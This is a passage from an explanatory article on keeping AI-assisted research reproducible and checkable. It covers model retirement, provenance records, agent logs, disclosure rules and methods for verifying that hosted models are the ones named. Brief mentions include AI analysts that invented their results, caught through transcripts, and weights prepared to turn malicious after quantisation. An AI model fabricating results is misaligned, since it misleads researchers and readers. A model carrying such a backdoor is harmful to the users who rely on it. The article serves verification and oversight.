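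Michaelov and colleagues also accept closed models in research on how AI affects people and society, since people mostly use closed products. For other work, they recommend an open-weight model whenever one will do, and they want reviewers to treat the unjustified use of a closed model as valid grounds for rejection. They argue from the logic of scientific inference and don't estimate how often conclusions based on closed models have turned out to be wrong. They say hosting companies and publicly funded facilities can run open-weight models cheaply. A hosted open-weight model is easier to identify exactly than a closed one, but the customer still has to trust the host about the number format and software.

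### Models that change or disappear

The best-known example of a changing model is in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (July 2023), in which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether a number is prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and many people took this as proof that the model had got worse.

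Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime, so a program could score 100% by always answering "prime", or 0% by always answering "not prime", without doing any mathematics. When they tried composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime". Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers to their test and still reported a fall in accuracy from 84% to 51%, which they attributed partly to the June version being less likely to follow instructions to reason step by step.

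The behaviour changed, but the first test could not show that an ability had been lost. Further tests on the original models could help settle the remaining dispute, but Michaelov and colleagues note that neither version of GPT-3.5 in the study is still available.

Most providers now offer pinned versions, model names that are supposed to keep referring to the same model. These names last for a year or two. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for specialised variants, but previews may get as little as two weeks. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 is due to shut down on 11 December 2026, after six months' notice, while the dated versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are getting only three months. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown.

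In *Model deprecations*, the equivalent list for the Claude models, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. The company has deprecated most of its models about a year after release, and Claude Opus 4.1, dated 5 August 2025, was retired exactly a year later. A peer-reviewed study can easily take more than a year to be published. Anthropic lists researchers' loss of access for "ongoing and comparative studies" among the downsides of retiring models.

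Requests for retired Claude models fail, but Google redirects requests for some retired models to newer ones. Since 8 October 2026, it has automatically sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, then eight weeks old, to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* lists a 1 December announcement that extends automatic routing to Gemini 2.5 models. On Google Cloud, however, a request for a retired model typically returns an error.

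Rerouting is convenient for a business whose application would otherwise stop working, but an error is better for a scientist. A script that requests Gemini 3.7 Flash will still run and produce results, and if it logs only the requested name, the log will identify the wrong model. A failed request makes the problem obvious. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date*, a thread on a Google developer forum, a student describes getting such an error from the model that a bachelor's thesis depended on.

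Researchers are also losing control of the sampling settings. Anthropic has removed temperature, top_p and top_k from the version of its programming interface dated 21 October 2026. The last two restrict the choice to the most likely tokens. Google deprecated the same three settings in July. Older papers often report running a closed model at temperature 0, but researchers can't do this with a current Claude model and can record the setting only as "provider's default".

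Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights (trained parameters) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, and hopes to make past models available again. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the pledge but repeats the objection that the weights could be lost if the company fails, and suggests arranging for someone else to take them over. For now, the pledge only keeps open the possibility of repeating old work, because researchers cannot run a model that is stored but not available to them.

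### Linking a result to what produced it

A list of versions and settings doesn't show which prompt went with which file, or which of several runs produced the published number. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, published PROV, a general scheme for recording such links. It has three basic building blocks. An entity is a thing, such as a file, a prompt or a number. An activity is something that happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for an activity, so the term covers more than AI agents.

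Suppose a researcher called Okafor uses an open-weight model to label 2,000 political speeches as hostile or not, and reports that 31% are hostile. In a simplified version of PROV's notation, the record might look like this:

```
entity(speeches, "speeches.csv, hash 5e1f...")
entity(prompt, "prompt_v3.txt, hash c07a...")
entity(labels, "labels.csv, hash 88d2...")
entity(result, "620 of 2,000 speeches hostile, 31%")
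activity(labelling, "12 Nov 2026, 14:02 to 15:40, temperature 0")
activity(counting, "12 Nov 2026, 15:52, count.py, hash 2b60...")
agent(model, "Qwen3-8B, hash 41b9..., in vLLM on one H100")
agent(okafor, "researcher")

used(labelling, speeches)
used(labelling, prompt)
wasAssociatedWith(labelling, model)
actedOnBehalfOf(model, okafor)
wasGeneratedBy(labels, labelling)
used(counting, labels)
wasAssociatedWith(counting, okafor)
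wasGeneratedBy(result, counting)
```

A reader who doubts the 31% can work backwards from the last line. The figure came from counting the labels, and the labels came from labelling the speeches with the third version of the prompt. If the reader reruns the labelling and gets a different file, they can quickly check whether their speeches, prompt or model differ from Okafor's by comparing hashes.

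The record gives no reason for using the third prompt. Perhaps the first two gave 24% and 38%, and Okafor preferred the middle result. PROV could also represent those earlier runs, but whoever writes the record decides whether to include them. PROV is well established, and in *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable*, Tiltack, Dong and colleagues (2026) count it among the standards that already solve much of the technical side of record-keeping. They add that knowing where evidence came from does not establish how good it is.

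### Transcripts of AI agents

The program that runs an AI agent can save each message, command and result as it occurs, so nobody has to write a PROV record by hand. Bertran and colleagues used such transcripts to catch AI analysts that had invented their results.

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an unusually complete record, kept by an agent that chooses its own research topics. The agent records its plans before it runs the experiments, and it can add to the record but not rewrite it. The record contains every request to a language model with its response and cost, all human input, and each claim with its evidence and whether it is exploratory. It also includes file hashes and one command that regenerates all the reported numbers, tables and figures without calling any AI model.

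Because the responses are saved on disk, that command lets anyone repeat the rest of the analysis years later, even if the model has been retired. The same method would work for Okafor's labels. But the command repeats only the steps after the model has answered, so a reader still can't find out whether the model would give similar answers if asked again. Readers also have to trust some things they can't check from the log. For example, the agent's instructions forbade it to read the files of earlier runs, but no access control stopped it from doing so.

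A transcript also doesn't show whether a human agreed with what the agent did. The system in *TRACE* (2026) links each change in a project's files to a record of the working session, which includes the researcher's exact instructions, the agent's choices and the checks it ran. Each piece of work has one of seven labels, including "not reviewed", "reviewed by a model" and "accepted by a person". Work counts as accepted only if someone explicitly records the acceptance.

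### Declarations and decision records

Most researchers who use AI work with a chat window or a coding assistant, and their papers record little about how they used it. The UC OSPO Network, a group of open-source programme offices at the University of California, reviewed 547 environmental science papers from 2024 to 2026 that used language models. The papers routinely named the model but almost never recorded which methods it had suggested, or which suggestions the researchers had accepted, revised or rejected.

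An AI Declaration is a small text file, readable by people and programs, that describes how AI contributed to a piece of software, a paper or a data set. The format is meant to make a basic record quick enough for everyone to create. The Netherlands eScience Center's *Provenance in the age of AI*, which introduces the format, estimates that adding a declaration takes about five minutes. The file has fields for the tools, their purpose, the rough share of AI work, human review, computing time and the person responsible. A checking program flags contradictions, such as an entry that no AI was used alongside a list of models.

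The post ends with its own declaration, which shows how little such a file can contain. It gives the model as "gemini-3.1", but Google's records for 2026 list several models with that number, including 3.1 Pro, 3.1 Flash-Lite and 3.1 Flash Image. The declarant estimates that the text is "mostly human", and the file includes no prompt or output. Readers can learn that AI helped and who takes responsibility, but they can't repeat or check what the model did. The format's makers are still looking for their first adopters and offer no evidence yet that it changes what researchers report or what readers can find out.

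Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, proposes that researchers keep a short record, during the work, of the choices that AI shaped, so that others can check them. Journals ask whether authors used AI, but AI systems now help decide what to study, and a statement such as "we used a chatbot to explore the literature" does not show this. Okafor might write that the model proposed four research questions, that she chose the one about hostility because the data were ready, and that she rejected a question about gender because she doubted the labels. The article is a Perspective, *PLOS Biology*'s format for expert comment, and reports no experiment to support the proposal. Such a record supplies the reasons missing from the PROV record, but repeating the work also requires the files and settings.

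Other proposals show what the entries could look like. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) proposes a minimal record of the claim, its intended use, the checks performed, anything unresolved, and the decision with a brief reason. Important decisions also get a date and a reviewer's name. DADR (Data Analysis Decision Records) is a file format that also lets software check whether the code of an analysis conforms to the recorded decisions. If Okafor records that she excluded speeches of under 100 words but her script keeps them, the check should catch it.

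The record may also need to include how a claim was interpreted. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) recommends settling the wording of a claim before testing it and recording who chose between possible readings. In a small trial with automatic checking tools, one reading of an ambiguous claim was proved and another refuted. A record containing only "verified" would have omitted the choice of reading, which determined the result.

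### Tying the record to the published version

Suppose that Okafor approves the sentence "31% of the sampled speeches were hostile", and an editor shortens it to "31% of speeches were hostile". The labels, the log and her approval are all genuine, but they belong to the earlier and weaker sentence. In September 2026, Tiltack and colleagues published a protocol, PAC-2026, that is designed to prevent this. Before publication, software checks six things about the exact version that readers will see:

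- the required evidence is attached to this version
- the required runs and files are present
- the record states what the researchers measured and what they did not
- an authorised person has approved this version
- the public page matches the approved record
- later challenges, corrections and withdrawals will be added without overwriting the original.

Each of the six checks returns a pass, a specific failure or "unverifiable". Publication requires all six to pass, so strong evidence can't make up for a missing approval. Researchers may leave something unmeasured if they say so in the record. An outsider can repeat the checks from the record alone and dispute a particular point.

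Tiltack and colleagues have so far tested the protocol only in-house. They built simplified formal models of it and used a computer to check 110,764 permitted states, and all 76 deliberately unsafe set-ups led to the expected violation or counterexample. Such tests are good at finding flaws in the rules, such as one in an earlier version that would have let software issue the proof of an approval before the approval itself. But no independent group has built the protocol from its specification, and no journal has tried it. The team also acknowledges that it designed the protocol before surveying the literature, and that nobody knows how often approvals go out of date in this way.

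The protocol can't detect undeclared influences, and it preserves mistaken approvals along with sound ones. Tiltack and colleagues cite an outside study in which a checker in commercial use accepted 291 of 302 answers labelled as unsupported. Attaching such a verdict to the exact text would make the error easier to trace but wouldn't prevent it. The protocol would therefore be most useful where several people edit a text after its approval, as in a large collaboration or a newsroom. It seems more elaborate than a researcher working alone would need.

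### Privacy, secrecy and the burden of keeping records

A complete transcript contains everything the researcher gave the model, which may include interviews, patient notes or a colleague's unpublished data. Researchers usually compromise by keeping the full record under restricted access and publishing the code, the settings and hashes of the confidential files. Anyone who later gets permission to see a file can check it against its hash to confirm that it is the original. Hashes protect long documents well, but an outsider can work out a short entry, such as a name or a yes-or-no answer, by hashing every plausible value until one matches. Vilhuber also suggests publishing log files, because they may be the only evidence that an analysis ran when nobody else is allowed to see the data.

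Providers also keep some details secret. According to Michaelov and colleagues, Claude is one of the few closed systems for which the provider publishes any part of the system prompt. They suggest that providers could offer the model without the surrounding software, as OpenAI did with the original GPT-3, or let customers control more of that software. A provider unwilling to do either could still show the details to independent auditors in confidence, similar to what *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes.

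Some services also withhold the model's chain of thought or return only a summary, so the researcher's record lacks the longest part of the output. This is a serious gap for anyone trying to find where an analysis went wrong, though even the full text might not reveal the real cause of an answer. Researchers can partly compensate by having the agent work in small steps that produce checkable results, such as code and intermediate tables, which others can verify without seeing the reasoning.

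A long agent session can produce thousands of pages of logs that nobody will read. The University of Göttingen's *AI tools for research* sensibly tells researchers to save prompts and outputs when the tool shaped research content, such as data labels or code, but not to archive every spelling suggestion. Software can also help people read the logs. Tiltack and colleagues mention LEDGER, a tool that turns agent sessions into maps linking each claim to its evidence. It also keeps the raw records, because the maps are inferences and may be wrong.

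The Scholarly Kitchen's *Back to Basics* (2026) argues that vague and overly demanding rules on reporting AI use have made researchers less open about it. This is less of a concern for logs that software keeps automatically than for forms that people must fill in, which is a good reason to automate as much of the record as possible.

Researchers also need to record their use of AI as they work. Research Information's *As AI adoption grows, how should research record it?* warns that researchers who use AI informally at many stages of a project may be unable to reconstruct what they did. *Patient-centered access to mental health care at selected life-course stages*, a literature review done with AI tools in 2026, includes a supplement that lists prompts, versions and human checks, as well as the details the researchers could no longer recover.

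*Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026) describes a stricter approach, in which software seals each entry with a hash as the work happens, under rules fixed in advance. The researchers followed one project this way and gave less weight to a second, which was reconstructed afterwards. The first project failed a test that its own team had set beforehand, and the team ended the work under its stopping rule. The sealed record preserved this unwelcome result, but this is only one case, and the researchers don't claim that their method improves research. Sealing shows only that nobody has altered an entry since. If the provider served a different model from the one it named, the sealed entry will contain the wrong name.

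## Checking that a provider ran the model it named

A provider may, by mistake or to save money, run a different model from the one it names. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, notes that the client of a hosted model receives only text and can't tell from it whether the provider quantised the weights more than it advertised or cut the answer short. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, lists other savings a user wouldn't see: switching to a smaller model when the servers are busy, skipping some of the model's layers, dropping part of a long conversation, allowing less reasoning, or reusing an answer to a similar question. *VeriLLM* (2025) notes that altering users' prompts for commercial reasons can also subtly change the output.

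### Why one answer is not enough

Different models can easily write the same sentence. Suppose the named model answers a question with "supported" 62% of the time, and a compressed version of it does so 58% of the time. The named model is only 1.07 times as likely as the compressed one to give that answer. Even a checker who knew both percentages exactly would need about 1,600 answers to tell the two models apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction.

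Longer answers contain more information, but less than their length suggests. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) compared three open-weight models with versions whose weights were compressed to 4 bits. Given the same preceding text and random numbers, the original and compressed versions chose the same token 92% to 93% of the time.

Two incidents in 2025 showed that this matters in practice. Several companies host Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot compared how their versions called software tools and found that some were only 61% to 72% similar to its reference version, although Karvonen and colleagues describe the measure as coarse. In the other incident, Anthropic disclosed a bug in its own service that had gone unnoticed for weeks. The bug kept Claude from choosing the most likely tokens, so it sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters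 in replies to English prompts or made obvious syntax errors in code. Such problems can happen without any dishonesty, and a better check would have helped Anthropic as much as its customers.

The available checks differ in what the checker needs and in what a pass establishes.

| Method | What the checker needs | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical test | Many answers from the provider and from a trusted copy of the model | The provider's answers have roughly the right distribution |
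| Rerun with a shared seed | The weights, prompt, settings and seed | The named model would have chosen nearly the same tokens |
| Fingerprint of internal activity | The weights and prompt, and extra data from the provider | The text is consistent with the named model |
| Exact recomputation | The weights, and a record of the hardware, software and batch sizes | The declared set-up gives the same numbers to the last bit |
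| Trusted hardware | A signed report from the chip | The chip loaded the approved program |
| Cryptographic proof | A published commitment to the model, and the proof | The committed model did the computation, or at least a stated share of it |

### Comparing many answers

Model Equality Testing, a method from Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), treats the provider as a black box. The checker collects answers to the same prompts from the provider and from a trusted source, and measures how similar the answers are within each group and between the groups. One simple measure of similarity counts the positions at which two texts have the same character. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is in its squared form

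MMD² = (average similarity within the trusted group) + (average similarity within the provider's group) − 2 × (average similarity between the groups)

If all three averages are 0.60, the result is 0, as it should be when both groups come from the same model. If the trusted answers' average similarity to each other stays at 0.60, but the provider's answers average 0.62 with each other and only 0.55 with the trusted ones, the result is 0.60 + 0.62 − 1.10 = 0.12. The checker then works out how often chance alone would give a value that large.

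The rank-based uniformity test, from Zhu and colleagues (2025), needs only one answer per prompt from the provider, but typically 100 from a copy of the model that the checker runs. The checker scores every answer by how highly the copy ranked its tokens, then finds where the provider's answer ranks among the copy's. If the provider is running the same model, every position is equally likely. If the provider's answers fall near one end too often, its setup differs in some way from the checker's.

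These tests don't require the provider's cooperation, and Model Equality Testing requires only text. A researcher could use it on a closed model by comparing today's answers with answers saved last month, though this would show only that the service had changed. The tests are worse at detecting small or occasional differences. Song reports that Model Equality Testing fails when the provider substitutes another model for 20% of requests or fewer. Karvonen and colleagues report that the rank-based test could not reliably distinguish a model with 8-bit weights from the original.

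### Rerunning an answer with the same random numbers

Checking is difficult largely because tokens are sampled randomly, so many different answers are plausible to a checker who doesn't know which random numbers the provider drew. Token-DiFR, short for "token divergence from reference", removes most of this uncertainty by having the provider and checker agree on a seed. The checker can then work out which token the named model should have produced at each position.

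Karvonen and colleagues built the method around Gumbel-max sampling, which adds seeded random noise to the logits, as SGLang's deterministic mode does. vLLM and most other modern server programs use it too. Each possible token i gets a total,

sᵢ = zᵢ + T · gᵢ

where zᵢ is its logit, T is the temperature and gᵢ is the noise, a random number from the Gumbel distribution. (A program can generate it by drawing u evenly between 0 and 1 and computing −ln(−ln u).) The program picks the token with the largest total.

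A short calculation shows why the probabilities match those of ordinary sampling. The chance that a Gumbel number is below x is exp(−e⁻ˣ). After dividing every sᵢ by T, we can multiply the probability density of token i's total at x by the chance that all the other totals are lower, and integrate over x:

P(i is chosen) = ∫ exp(zᵢ/T) · e⁻ˣ · exp(−e⁻ˣ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)) dx = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The seed fixes all the gᵢ, so if the provider and checker still disagree about a token, their logits must differ. The Token-DiFR score of a claimed token t measures by how much it lost in the checker's calculation:

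δ(t) = maxⱼ sⱼ − sₜ

Suppose the temperature is 1 and there are three possible tokens.

| Token | Logit | Noise | Total | Score if the provider returns this token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 2.3 |

The checker expects token 2. Without the seed, none of the three tokens would look odd, because the model gives them probabilities of 56%, 34% and 10%. With the seed, token 1 is close enough to being selected that a rounding difference might conceivably explain it, while token 3 would require the logits to be badly wrong.

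A single token gives little evidence, so the checker averages the scores of many tokens, after capping very large scores so that a few cannot dominate. The checker first scores text from set-ups known to run the model they name, to measure the range of disagreement that rounding alone produces. It then flags providers whose averages are above that range. As with LLM-42's checks, processing a finished answer is faster than generating it, typically by three to five times.

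At temperature 0 the noise term disappears and no seed is needed, so anyone with an open-weight model's weights can already test any company that hosts it. At higher temperatures, the test requires the provider to accept a seed from the user and disclose how it samples. Karvonen and colleagues have not tested the method on speculative decoding, a common shortcut where a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check.

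### How well the scores separate good service from bad

The researchers generated text from 2,000 prompts with each of three models, using both honest set-ups and set-ups with a deliberate fault. They checked all of it on H200 GPUs. The table shows, for two of the models, the share of tokens on which provider and checker agreed. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model.

| What the "provider" ran | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
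|---|---|---|
| The named set-up, on the checker's type of GPU | 99% | nearly 100% |
| The named set-up, on an older type of GPU (A100) | 99% | 97% |
| The named set-up, with different server software | 99% | 95% |
| Stored intermediate results (the KV cache) cut to 8 bits | 97% | 96% |
| Weights cut to 4 bits | 92% | 93% |
| The wrong seed | 76% | 85% |

The paper reports that over 98% of tokens match between an honest provider and the checker. This holds for the two smaller models, but Qwen3-30B-A3B fell below 98% in some honest set-ups. With different server software, its tokens matched the checker's less often than they did with the 8-bit fault. The researchers considered that software too different to count as honest noise and left it out of their main results for this model. That choice is defensible, but it shows that someone has to decide how much variation is acceptable before a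 provider can pass or fail the test.

Token-DiFR detects 4-bit compression within 300 tokens, with an AUC above 0.999. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty batch scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A checker who accuses providers of cheating will also want few false alarms. On a stricter version of the measure, which counts only thresholds with at most 1% false alarms, Token-DiFR scored 0.977 with 300 tokens from Qwen3-30B-A3B and needed 1,000 tokens, still a small amount of text, to reach 1.000.

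Detection was weaker when the honest comparison group mixed different GPUs. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the extra variation hid both a temperature change from 1.0 to 1.1, even with 10,000 tokens, and a simulated bug that made the program choose at random between the two top tokens 1% of the time. A few thousand tokens were enough to detect the temperature change when the checker's hardware and software matched the provider's. When the researchers kept only the most extreme scores, about one in 10,000, they detected the bug perfectly from 10,000 tokens. A fault that affects few tokens may barely change the average score, so a checker should probably track several summaries of the same scores.

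In November 2025, the team tested five companies that hosted Llama 3.1 8B, using about half a million tokens from each at temperature 0. Groq's scores were close to those of the uncompressed model, and SiliconFlow's were close to those of the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference, but Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older template with an older system prompt, which likely explains much of the gap. A high score therefore shows that the provider is running something different, but not necessarily worse.

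The same ambiguity arises when the provider openly serves a compressed model. Researchers had already shown that an attacker can prepare weights that behave normally at full precision but maliciously after quantisation, so a user may want to tell honest compression from tampering. *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level* tested whether Token-DiFR could do this on three small models, using the full-precision model as the reference. Token-DiFR flagged even the honest 4-bit versions, as expected of a method designed to detect 4-bit compression. When calibrated on an honest 4-bit version instead, it flagged every tampered model tested and no clean ones.

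### Fingerprints of the model's internal activity

Tokens are a coarse signal because different calculations often produce the same token. The activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to its logits, differ slightly even when the token is the same. In some methods, the provider therefore sends a short summary of the activations with each answer. The checker runs the same text through the named model and compares the summaries.

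TOPLOC, from Ong and colleagues (2025), records the 128 largest activations in the model's final hidden layer and their positions, and encodes them in 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. Activation-DiFR uses a random projection instead. The provider and the checker use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix P, which has only a few rows. The provider sends f = P·a, where a is its list of 4,096 or more activations at one token. The checker computes f̂ = P·â from its own activations â, and the score is the distance ‖f − f̂‖. Random projections approximately preserve the distances between long lists of numbers, so a few entries are enough to show that two calculations differed.

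Karvonen and colleagues detected 4-bit weights from as few as two tokens with Activation-DiFR, with an AUC above 0.999. In their hardest comparison, which involved an 8-bit KV cache and two types of GPU, Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token to reach an AUC of 0.999, while TOPLOC needed 32. The provider and checker don't need to share a sampling seed, but the provider has to change its software to record the data.

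A matching fingerprint shows that a text is consistent with the model, but not that the model wrote it. Anyone could run a paragraph of this section through Llama 3.1 8B and get a valid Llama fingerprint for words that Llama did not choose. The check covers the calculation from the text to the activations, but not the step in which the program picks the next token. A provider still has to run the full model to produce the fingerprint, so the check protects against providers that skip this work to save money. The checker also needs Token-DiFR to get evidence about how the tokens were chosen, and Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both checks where the stakes are high.

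### Recomputing every bit

All these methods tolerate small differences because their designers assume a checker cannot reproduce the provider's rounding. Cankaya (2026) disputes this in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*. A server that doesn't use batch-invariant routines can still give a repeatable answer if the checker knows enough about the conditions it ran under. Besides the weights, hardware and software versions that any full record would include, the provider has to log the batch size at each step and how it divided the work between GPUs. Only the batch size changes while a server is running, and it adds one number per step to the log. The checker also needs the seed if the temperature was above 0.

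In tests with ordinary server software, repeated runs under the same conditions gave identical results, even on different GPUs of the same type. The checker doesn't need the same type of GPU. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates the rounding of four types of NVIDIA GPU. For one attention block of Qwen3-4B and a 4,000-token text, the program reproduced all 71 million intermediate values that Cankaya compared.

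Some routines for integer-quantised weights were exceptions, because they add numbers in whatever order the threads finish. These routines made Kimi-K2-Thinking's output unrepeatable. Qi and colleagues found that a prompt alone in its batch could get different answers on an H100, which suggests that there are further exceptions. The imitation program also doesn't yet cover chips from other makers or mixture-of-experts models, which include most of the largest models.

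Where exact recomputation works, the checker no longer has to decide how much difference is acceptable. A mismatch means that the record is wrong somewhere, whether in the weights, the software or the type of GPU. The checker also needs to rerun only a sample. If a fraction p of the provider's records are false, the chance that k randomly chosen records include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

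If one record in 1,000 is false, checking 3,200 records gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, regardless of how many requests the provider handles.

### Closed models

Users of a closed model cannot rerun it because they do not have the weights. The provider, or an auditor with access to the weights, could use the same methods to check the provider's servers, but the public would have to trust the result they reported. Two other approaches can give outsiders evidence without revealing the model.

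One approach is trusted hardware. Some recent chips, including the H100, can run a program in a protected mode and issue a signed report that identifies what they loaded. Song cites measurements on an H100 in which the protected mode cut throughput by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4% with one. The slowdown is small, but the user has to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware and the chip's resistance to physical snooping. The approach also limits the provider to certain chips, which Song notes don't include Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

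The other approach is a cryptographic proof, which relies on mathematics rather than trust in a manufacturer. The provider publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the weights without revealing them. It can then attach to each answer a proof that the committed weights produced that answer. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the user learns nothing else about the weights.

A classic trick lets a checker confirm a large calculation without repeating it. Suppose a provider claims that multiplying matrix A by matrix B gives C. The checker picks a random list of numbers r and compares A·(B·r) with C·r. Multiplying a matrix by a list takes far less work than multiplying two matrices, and if C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ. Modern proof systems extend this idea to every step of a language model's computation and also hide A, B and C from the checker.

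Producing such proofs is slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, an influential system from 2024, takes 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B. The paper proposes a much faster check, in which the provider commits to its calculation in about 6 milliseconds and the checker needs about 12 milliseconds. This check lacks the cryptographic guarantee and relies on assumptions about how well different models can be told apart.

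Full proofs have become much faster. Solberg proves a 4,096-token sequence through Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for about 6.4 cents. Proving still takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation itself. The proofs are also large and would eventually leak the weights, so *Sable* suits open-weight models and auditors better than closed services.

The provider also has to serve users an integer version of the model in place of the original, because these systems prove statements about whole numbers and models normally run in floating-point arithmetic. In Solberg's test, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Exam scores drop less, and integer versions of two other models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test.

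### FlashProve and FlashProve-Next

FlashProve, which Anthropic released in 2026, is a zero-knowledge system for much larger models. Solberg describes a test on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 16 billion of its roughly 400 billion parameters for each token. On one H100, FlashProve proves about 111 tokens a second when it handles 24 windows of 1,024 tokens together, and each proof is about 18.8 megabytes. Song puts the proving time per GPU at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary server needs to read the same text.

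FlashProve also works on an integer version of the model. This version's most likely token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. By default, a proof confirms only one token, the most likely continuation of the text in the window. The provider can choose to have every token of a reply checked, but against a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and if the provider cuts a reply short, the shortened reply still passes.

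Song, an independent researcher, published FlashProve-Next in November 2026. It is designed for closed services as they run in practice, with floating-point arithmetic and random sampling. The provider commits to the weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule. While the model writes, the server records its intermediate results. Afterwards, the system picks pieces of the calculation at random and proves that each is correct to within the rounding error expected for that step.

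Because FlashProve-Next checks only samples, it has to tolerate some bad computation. At the default setting, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every reply and still pass. Song chose this threshold on the grounds that the common ways to save money affect much more of the computation. Sending a request to a smaller model, for example, makes every piece of the calculation wrong. In one test, quantising the weights affected 68% of the computation, weighted by the compute each piece requires. This rises to 100% under the system's final accounting rule, which also counts errors in the steps that feed into each piece.

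If a share σ of the computation is bad, k random samples miss all of it with probability (1 − σ)ᵏ. A stricter threshold, meaning a smaller σ, therefore requires more samples.

| Bad computation tolerated | Samples per reply | Proving cost relative to the default |
|---|---|---|
| just under 50% | 315 | 1 |
| just under 30% | 615 | 1.95 |
| just under 20% | 981 | 3.1 |
| just under 10% | 2,073 | 6.6 |

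Even the default is slow. With a lighter setting of 153 samples, Song needed about 570 seconds to prove a reply that Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, had written in 5.5 seconds, about 103 times as long. Checking the proof took about 11 seconds on an ordinary processor. Song therefore suggests that providers commit to every reply but prove only a random 1% of them. The largest model with a full-reply proof so far has 4 billion parameters, and that run used only a few samples, so the computation needed for a frontier model is still unknown.

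An honest provider can also fail the check. When Song tested an unmodified Qwen3-0.6B with one of PyTorch's default settings on, 2,268 of the 3,024 results checked in certain steps were outside the permitted rounding error. Turning the setting off and using a more precise final step reduced throughput by only 1% to 3%. A provider would have to find all such settings before launch, on every type of chip it uses.

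If proofs become practical to generate, researchers could log the commitment and a proof instead of relying on the model's name. The commitment covers the weights, hidden prompts and number formats, so a later reader could tell whether two replies came from the same configuration without knowing what it was.

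## Telling readers that AI was used

Readers won't ask which model wrote a text, or check whether the provider really ran that model, unless they know a model was involved. The author can disclose this, or software can detect a mark in the output. A disclosure can explain what the AI did, but readers have to trust the author. A mark doesn't require that trust, but it contains much less information and is easy to lose.

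### What journals, preprint servers and funders ask for

The large publishers broadly agree that authors may use AI if they disclose it and may not list it as an author, but they differ on what to disclose and where. *Science* asks authors to mention AI in the cover letter and acknowledgements, and to give the tool, its version and the full prompt in the methods section. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, asks authors to disclose help with writing in the acknowledgements and help with analysis in the methods. Springer Nature has exempted AI-assisted copy editing from disclosure. *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (De Bie, 2026) reports that Springer has told one journal's editorial board that it will require every new manuscript to include a statement on AI by the end of 2026.

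The preprint server arXiv asks authors to report significant use of text-generating AI in line with the standards of their field. The US National Science Foundation encourages applicants to describe any use of generative AI in a grant proposal. Since September 2025, the National Institutes of Health has refused to consider applications substantially developed by AI.

A statement can satisfy many of these rules and still be nearly useless. Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues (2026), in *Inspectable AI for Science*, give the example of declaring that a language model helped with "language editing", which tells a reader little about how AI shaped the document. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences to require detailed statements, and opens with one. It names GPT-5.6 Sol and lists what the model did: it found examples of computer use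 in mathematics, searched for legal precedents, supplied words when Kretschmer could remember only their definitions, and helped with the bibliography. Kretschmer wrote all the text. The statement is two sentences long, so detail need not be a burden.

### A draft global standard

An international group is trying to replace this patchwork with one standard for research articles. The project is a focus track of the 2026 World Conference on Research Integrity, and its backers include the International Science Council and the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals. *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, McNeice and colleagues, 2026) sets out the draft standard for the second of three consultation rounds, which ran from July to October.

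Under the draft, authors would disclose AI use that substantively influences the research or its reporting, including by shaping or replacing human judgement. They would ask whether a peer in their field would reasonably need to know about the use to understand how they did the research or assess its reliability. Spellchecking and formatting generally fall below the threshold. A decision delegated to AI counts even if a person checked it later, and many minor uses can add up to a substantive one.

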